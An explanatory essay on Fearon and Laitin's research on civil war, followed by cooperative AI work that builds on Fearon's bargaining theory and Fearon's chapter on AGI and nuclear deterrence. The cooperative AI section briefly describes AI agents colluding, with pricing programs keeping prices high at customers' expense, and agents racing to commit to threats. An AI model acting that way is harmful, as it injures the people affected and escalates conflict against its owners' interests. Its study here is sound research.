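Most wars since 1945 have been fought within states, often between ethnic groups rather than governments. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) estimated that wars between states killed about 3.3 million people in battle from 1945 to 1999, while civil wars killed at least 16.2 million. In the 1990s, many journalists and scholars blamed ethnic hatred for the civil wars.

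In a 1996 article, the same two authors began with the observation that ethnic groups rarely fight. Among neighbouring groups in Africa from 1960 to 1979, only about 5 pairs in 10,000 had a recorded violent conflict in any given year. In their model, members of two groups meet at random to trade, and each can cheat the other. People know the reputations of others in their own group but can't tell members of the other group apart, so someone cheated by an outsider doesn't know which one to punish.

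One solution is for the victim's whole group to retaliate against anyone from the cheat's group. Fear of such a feud keeps people honest, but a single misunderstanding can start one. Alternatively, each group can punish its own cheats while the other group refrains from retaliating. Suppose a trader gains 5 by cheating an outsider but loses 10 when their own community shuns them. Cheating then leaves the trader 5 worse off, and a false accusation harms only one person. Both arrangements can sustain peace, but policing within groups survives mistakes better. It requires each community to be willing and able to punish its own members for the benefit of outsiders.

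### Which countries have civil wars

The 2003 study covers 161 countries that had at least half a million people in 1990. Fearon and Laitin counted a conflict as a civil war if the state fought organised groups that wanted to take power nationally or in a region, or to change government policy. The conflict also had to cause at least 1,000 deaths in total, an average of at least 100 a year, and at least 100 on each side. They found 127 such wars from 1945 to 1999 and left the 13 anticolonial wars out of their main analysis.

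About 2.31 civil wars began each year over the whole period, with no clear trend, but only 1.85 ended, so unresolved wars accumulated. There was no sudden increase after the Cold War, and the 25 wars under way in 1999 matched the level of the mid-1980s.

Fearon and Laitin used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic of a country multiplies the odds that a civil war starts in a given year. The coefficient for income per head, in thousands of dollars, was −0.344, so an income $1,000 lower multiplied the odds by e^0.344, or about 1.41. The table gives the estimated chance that a civil war would start within ten years, with the country's other characteristics held at typical values.

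| Characteristic | Comparison | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head (1985 dollars) | $573; $1,995; $9,505 | 18%; 11%; 1% |
| Mountainous land | None; about half | 6.5%; 13.2% |
| Population | 1.4 million; 56.3 million | 6.4%; 16.4% |
| Fuel above a third of export revenue | No; yes | 10%; 21% |

Recent political instability raised the yearly odds of civil war by 67%. In a state's first two years of independence, the odds were more than five times as high as in other years.

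The authors explained these results through insurgency, in which small bands of lightly armed fighters operate from the countryside. A few hundred guerrillas can sustain a long war if the government can't find them. Mountains help them hide, and a large population is harder for the government to watch. Rebels who know their villages well can also frighten people out of informing on them. The close networks that let an ethnic group police its own members can help rebels deter informers, although rebels without a separate ethnic identity can have the same advantage.

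In this account, poverty matters mainly because poor states have weak police and armies. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, who later wrote with Fearon, gave more weight to the money and recruits available to rebels. Under either explanation, poorer countries would have more civil wars. Fearon and Laitin preferred their own partly because school enrolment and the share of young men predicted war less well than income did, but admitted that this was not conclusive.

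### Ethnic diversity and exclusion from power

Many summaries overstate the finding about ethnicity. Diverse countries had more civil wars, but they were also poorer, and the relationship disappeared once Fearon and Laitin compared countries with similar incomes. Diversity might still cause war indirectly by keeping countries poor. Their main measure of diversity was the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different ethnolinguistic groups. With other factors held constant, moving from 0 to 1 on this scale raised the odds of war by an estimated 18%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 43% decrease to an increase of about 145%, so the study found no clear effect of diversity but did not rule one out.

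Fearon and Laitin classed 51% of the wars outside the colonial empires as ethnic and another 18% as mixed or ambiguous. But they argued that ethnic differences and grievances are too common to explain why war breaks out in one country and not another. Measures of democracy, inequality and discrimination against minority languages and religions did not predict war either.

Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min argued in 2010 that these measures left out the most important factor, who holds power. In a country where one group makes up 80% of the population and another 20%, the chance that two randomly chosen people come from different groups is 32% whether the groups share power, the majority rules alone, or the minority shuts out everyone else. The three researchers used expert judgements of ethnic groups' access to government around the world and found that groups excluded from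 power were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost it, were large, or had fought before.

This study is a better test of grievances because it compares groups rather than whole countries. Its result is compatible with the 2003 finding about diversity but undermines the broader claim that grievances don't help predict civil war. Exclusion may not be the whole cause, though, since governments have reason to exclude groups they already expect to rebel.

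Cederman and Luc Girardin had made an earlier version of the argument, reporting that countries where ethnic minorities ruled were more prone to civil war. Fearon, Kimuli Kasara and Laitin replied in 2007, using their own worldwide data on leaders' ethnicity, and found at most a weak tendency of this kind. Their reply concerned minority rule and does not settle the later findings about particular excluded groups.

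Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke raised a different objection in 2010, that a statistically significant variable can still be of little use for forecasting. The 2003 model did not put the chance of war above 50% for any of the 107 onsets in their test. Most of its predictive power came from income and population, and several other statistically significant variables added almost nothing.

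A 50% threshold is very demanding for such a rare event. Even the poor country in the table has a risk of only about 2% a year, so the model could be right about relative risk without ever putting the chance of war above 50%. But the objection does limit the model's value to policymakers. It can help them identify countries at higher risk over a decade, but is of little use for predicting where the next war will start.

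### Commitment problems inside states

The high risk in newly independent states fits an argument that Fearon made in a 1998 chapter on ethnic war. When an empire or federation collapses, a minority may end up in a new state that the majority controls. The majority's promise to respect the minority's rights is then no more believable than a rising state's promise of restraint, because the new government will grow stronger as it builds its army and police.

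Suppose a minority has a 50% chance of winning independence by fighting now and a 20% chance in a few years. Independence is worth 1 to the minority, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1. War now is therefore worth 0.4 to the minority, but later the government need only offer terms worth 0.1 to keep it from fighting. Both sides would prefer a lasting settlement that gives the minority 0.5 over war, but the government will have reason to break it once the minority is weaker, so the minority has reason to fight now. Fearon used this logic to explain why Serbs in Croatia took up arms in 1991. Such a war can start even if the minority doesn't hate the majority, and an outside power that could enforce the settlement might prevent it. The statistics on new states don't prove the argument, however, because a new state with a weak army is also an easier target for rebels who don't fear a broken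 settlement.

In 2004 Fearon extended the idea to explain why some civil wars last for decades. A government under pressure may offer a rebellious region self-rule, but it will want to take back control when it recovers. Rebels who expect this have reason to keep fighting while the government is weak, in the hope of winning something it can't later reverse. This can happen even when both sides know each other's strength, so the model avoids Powell's objection that hidden information can't explain long wars.

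Fearon found that wars arising from coups or popular revolutions tended to be short, because they usually end once one side controls the capital. Wars lasted longer when rebels earned money from contraband such as opium or diamonds, and in what he called "sons of the soil" conflicts, in which a minority on the edge of a country fights over land with migrants from the dominant group. Contraband can prolong a war simply by funding it, so that result is weak evidence about the role of broken promises. Land conflicts are better evidence for the model, because a government whose supporters want the land has a lasting reason to take back any self-rule it grants.

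## Cooperative AI and Fearon's own views on AI

Two programs that bargain for different owners can miss a deal both owners would prefer, for the same reasons that governments and rebels keep fighting. Each program may conceal what its owner would accept, or neither may be able to rely on the other to keep to the terms. This possibility brought Fearon's work into cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and the people using them can reach outcomes that leave all parties better off.

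### From causes of war to failures of cooperation

Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2020) set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. "Transformative" AI means systems that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton feared that such systems, or people using them, might fight or extort one another, and that the losses would grow as the systems became more capable.

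Clifton took three explanations for conflict from Fearon's 1995 article: private information, commitment problems and disputes over things the parties can't divide. Clifton then dropped the third, following Powell's argument that a lottery could replace a war over an indivisible prize. In Clifton's version, the lottery is a computer simulation of the war that both sides trust, and the simulated winner gets the prize. As with Powell's lottery, someone would still have to hold the loser to the result.

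In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (December 2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed cooperative AI as a research field. Most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper cites five of Fearon's works.

| Fearon's work | Claim for which Dafoe and colleagues cite it |
|---|---|
| 1995 article on war | Agents with conflicting interests have reason to misrepresent what they know; rational agents fail to cooperate only because of information or commitment problems |
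| 1997 article on signals | An agent can make a commitment by sinking costs |
| 1998 chapter and 2004 article on civil war | Civil war may follow when rulers can't make believable promises or can't trust their challengers' promises |
| 2020 talk | Designing institutions is the harder and more important cooperation problem |

Sinking costs is a poor example of a commitment because, in Fearon's 1997 model, it can reveal a leader's resolve but, unlike tying hands, doesn't give the leader a new reason not to retreat.

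The 1995 article had more influence on the structure of the field. Dafoe and colleagues list four abilities that agents need to cooperate. Understanding other agents and communicating with them help when information is missing or false. Commitment helps when agents have all the relevant information but still fail to cooperate. Institutions, such as norms, contracts and courts, support the other three.

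The arms race between states A and B is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. More information can't end it, because both states already know all the payoffs. But suppose A could bind itself to disarm if and only if B disarms. B would then get 3 by disarming and 2 by arming, so it would disarm.

Fearon's argument concerned states that can bargain over what they dispute, and his two categories fit cooperation in general less well. Suppose two hunters know that each gets 1 if both hunt a stag, nothing for hunting hares, and loses 1.2 for hunting a stag alone. Each will hunt the stag only if at least 55% sure that the other will, so they may both end up with hares. Dafoe and colleagues reasonably treat this as a communication problem, since a simple announcement would solve it, but the hunters aren't hiding anything and would have no reason to break a deal.

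### Playing the game and designing it

Fearon himself used a different division when he addressed AI researchers at *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues 2020), a workshop held on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop's organisers included Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic.

In *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, Fearon distinguished cooperating under given rules from changing the rules. In the first case, people's preferences and constraints are fixed, and the difficulty is reaching a good outcome when worse ones are also stable, as in the stag hunt. In the second, which economists call mechanism design, someone shapes the constraints or preferences so that people's own choices lead to a better outcome. Fearon noted that the distinction is much older than economic theory and central to philosophers' arguments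 about life without government.

In the arms game, a designer could fine any state that arms. With a fine of 2, A would get 2 instead of 4 by arming against a disarmed B, and 0 instead of 2 if both armed. Disarming would then be better for A whatever B did. Finding someone to collect the fine is the hard part, because under anarchy the two states would have to create that authority themselves, and each would need some assurance that the other would obey it.

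Fearon thought it fairly clear how AI could help agents reach good outcomes under existing rules, but less clear how it could help design the rules. He asked whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design". Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people could decide what an institution should achieve and let an AI system work out the rules. They acknowledge that these rules might work well but be too complicated to understand, and that people may value a simple voting system partly because they can see how it works.

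### Agents that learn to make binding deals

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues built a game in which artificial agents can overcome commitment problems. In an appendix, they cite Fearon's 1995 article, along with work by Powell and by Dafoe and colleagues, for the distinction between information problems and commitment problems, but they don't use his bargaining model.

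In each round of the game, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees everyone's proposals, and decides whether to commit to the full set. The proposed actions take effect if everyone commits; otherwise, all agents are free to choose again. An agent can therefore offer to cooperate without risking exploitation, because its offer binds it only if it has accepted what the others offer.

The agents are small neural networks that learn by trial and error to increase their own rewards. When an agent adjusts its proposals, the learning method accounts for the proposals' effect on the other agents' willingness to commit. Ordinary methods don't account for this effect because they treat other agents as part of the environment. Zhu and colleagues tested one version in which the method could use the other agents' actual decision rules and another in which each agent had to estimate them. They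 also tried adding a penalty during training for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than with no deal.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with several others and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Method | Help available to the agents | Result |
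|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' method | A joint plan that binds if all accept it | Mutual cooperation |
| Independent learning | None | Mutual defection |
| Contracts | Agreed transfers of reward | Mutual defection |
| Free mediator | A third party that aims for the highest total reward | Second-best total |
| Constrained mediator | The same, but agents must have no reason to depart from its advice | No stable outcome |

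The agents almost always defected when they failed to reach a joint commitment, so the cooperation came from the binding plan rather than from greater generosity. Zhu and colleagues attribute the contracts' failure partly to the lack of hand-written rules suited to this game, so the comparison doesn't show that contracts are generally worse.

In a second game, two agents move along a short track. For every square one advances, it gains one point and the other loses two. Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to stay back, but agents using the other methods did not. In a third game, one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, so no single-round deal helps both. Once the agents could commit to plans for several rounds, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 a round instead of nothing.

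In a public goods game, each agent decides whether to pay 1 into a fund, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Groups of two, three, five and ten agents all accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time. But the group's total reward was only about 2.0 for five agents and 3.7 for ten, against possible totals of 2.5 and 5. Each contribution adds 0.5 to the total, so these are roughly the rewards that four contributors out of five, or seven out of ten, would produce. With one contributor fewer, those who paid would lose money and do better to refuse. The agents seem to have learned plans in which some contribute nothing and the rest gain just enough to accept.

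The experiment leaves out the main difficulties in Fearon's theory. The agents see the whole state of the game, so none has private information about its strength or costs. The game also enforces every agreement, whereas no authority does this for states. In the terms of Fearon's talk, the researchers designed good rules and the agents learned to play by them.

### Can software agents do without an enforcer?

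Programs might be able to make binding commitments that governments can't. Clifton describes a result that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Two players each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. If both submit the same program, which cooperates when the two codes are identical and defects otherwise, they cooperate without a court or a repeated relationship. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

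This solution is fragile. A program would defect against another that was written with the same intentions but had slightly different code. A program's code also may not be what controls its actions. Clifton gives the example of two robots that must each press a button. Each can read the other's program, but can't be sure that the program decides which button the robot presses. A state that inspected a rival's AI system would have the same doubt.

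Inspection could also reduce the problem of private information. Clifton draws on a 2011 result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay about states that know each other's costs but not each other's strength. Suppose each of two states is equally likely to be strong or weak. Equals have even chances in a war, and a strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time. A strong state that can't see its rival's strength expects to win 65% of the time, so it won't accept less than 0.65 of the prize minus its cost of fighting. Both may be strong, and a settlement that always keeps the peace must satisfy both, which is possible only if

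2 × (0.65 − c) ≤ 1

The cost of fighting, c, must therefore be at least 0.15 of the prize for each state. If each state could see the other's true strength, any positive cost would leave room for a deal. But a weak agent would prefer not to be inspected, and revealing an advantage can destroy it, as would have happened if Japan had disclosed its plan of attack in 1904.

Agents that can make binding commitments can also commit to threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have reason to do it first. Clifton calls this a commitment race. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point, the other driver gains 1, and each loses 10 in a crash. If they choose independently, the game has an equilibrium in which each drives straight 10% of the time, and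 they crash in 1% of games. If both can lock in their choice before seeing what the other has done, they may crash even though each knows all the payoffs. Audience costs create a similar danger when two leaders have both escalated too far to back down.

Clifton proposes a more careful threat, which an agent will carry out only if the other refuses a reasonable split. That requires the two to agree on what is reasonable. Suppose they must divide 100 units of computing time, and each unit is worth twice as much to A as to B. If A has committed to equal shares, it will insist on 50 units. If B has committed to equal benefits, it will insist on about 67. They have no secrets, and both can bind themselves perfectly, but their commitments are incompatible. Clifton points out that an agreed procedure for making and answering offers would be safer than a single demand. However, the agents would have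 to adopt it before they made their commitments.

Fearon argued that rational people with the same information reach the same estimate of who would win, but two AI systems with different training might not. Clifton notes that bargaining over whose estimate to use could raise the same difficulties. Clifton also doubts that advanced systems will always behave like rational agents, since training may give them human-like rules of thumb and people may make the final decisions. An AI system's owner, like a leader who sends others to fight, may escape some of the losses from a conflict.

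A successful deal can also harm others. Dafoe and colleagues warn that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high together, at customers' expense. They also point out that the ability to make believable promises helps in making threats. They suggest that agreements requiring everyone's consent, such as the joint plans in the 2025 experiment, may favour cooperation more than commitments that one agent can make alone.

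### Fearon on AGI and nuclear weapons

The AI researchers drew these conclusions about software, while Fearon's own recent writing on AI concerns states. His chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" is about AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. It appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, commissioned the collection with Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and published it in September 2025.

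Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from existing systems to superintelligence. He argues that none of it is likely to let one state conquer another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. Such weapons can destroy an attacker's cities even if its army is winning, and a country that grew enormously rich through AGI would still face that threat. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

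Fearon thinks nuclear weapons change what decides a serious crisis, though they don't rule out war. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and skill matter most, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the issue may outbid a stronger one.

To escape this situation, a state would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to achieve either. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, choose routes at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. It could also get around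 a perfect missile shield by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country or releasing underwater drones near the attacker's ports.

Fearon concedes that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders or officers. But he objects to arguments that give AGI any power imaginable, and compares them to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He adds that if AGI conferred godlike powers, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

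He does expect AGI to affect conventional war. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that overall it would favour defenders, because attackers must expose themselves when they cross ground. If both sides could break into each other's military networks, neither could be sure that its own systems would work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war. If only one side could do this, it would gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

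Fearon is most concerned about dangers from individuals and small groups. AGI might help them build biological or chemical weapons, or spread propaganda that destroys the trust a society needs to act together. The United States and China share an interest in preventing the spread of such weapons, as Washington and Moscow once did in limiting the spread of nuclear ones. But biological research has great benefits, and inspectors would find it hard to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might threaten security by pursuing goals of their own.

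Fearon also describes limits on what AGI could do for government that bear on his 2020 question about constitutional design. It could not discover the best way to distribute health care, because that depends on what people value. It also could not find a rule for combining everyone's preferences that meets the economist Kenneth Arrow's modest conditions, because Arrow proved that none exists. An AI system could still help people design better institutions, but they would have to choose its aims and accept some compromises.

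Other contributors to the collection are more worried about war between states. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. This follows the logic of Fearon's 1995 model of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival becomes too strong to bargain with. Fearon doesn't apply that model to AGI in his chapter, but his argument gives reason to doubt two of its conditions. He doubts that AGI would greatly increase a state's chance of conquering a nuclear rival, and a nuclear war would be extraordinarily destructive.

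In Powell's version of the model, the decision to attack depends heavily on how much the attack would destroy. If war would destroy half of everything at stake, a patient declining state would not attack even if its rival's chance of winning were about to rise from zero to certainty. But if sabotaging the rival's data centres destroyed only a twentieth of what was at stake, a rise of little more than five percentage points in that chance would be enough to justify it, provided that the sabotage removed the threat for good. Sabotage that only delayed the rival would be worth less.

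Fearon's case about such limited attacks depends on his claim that a rival's AGI would not bring a decisive military advantage. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, right or wrong. Fearon guesses that few leaders would risk a premeditated nuclear strike based on an untested belief. He sees more danger in an intense crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike first. He also accepts that states may respond to AGI by building more weapons and adopting riskier ways of controlling them. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, whose security still depends on conventional forces and allies.
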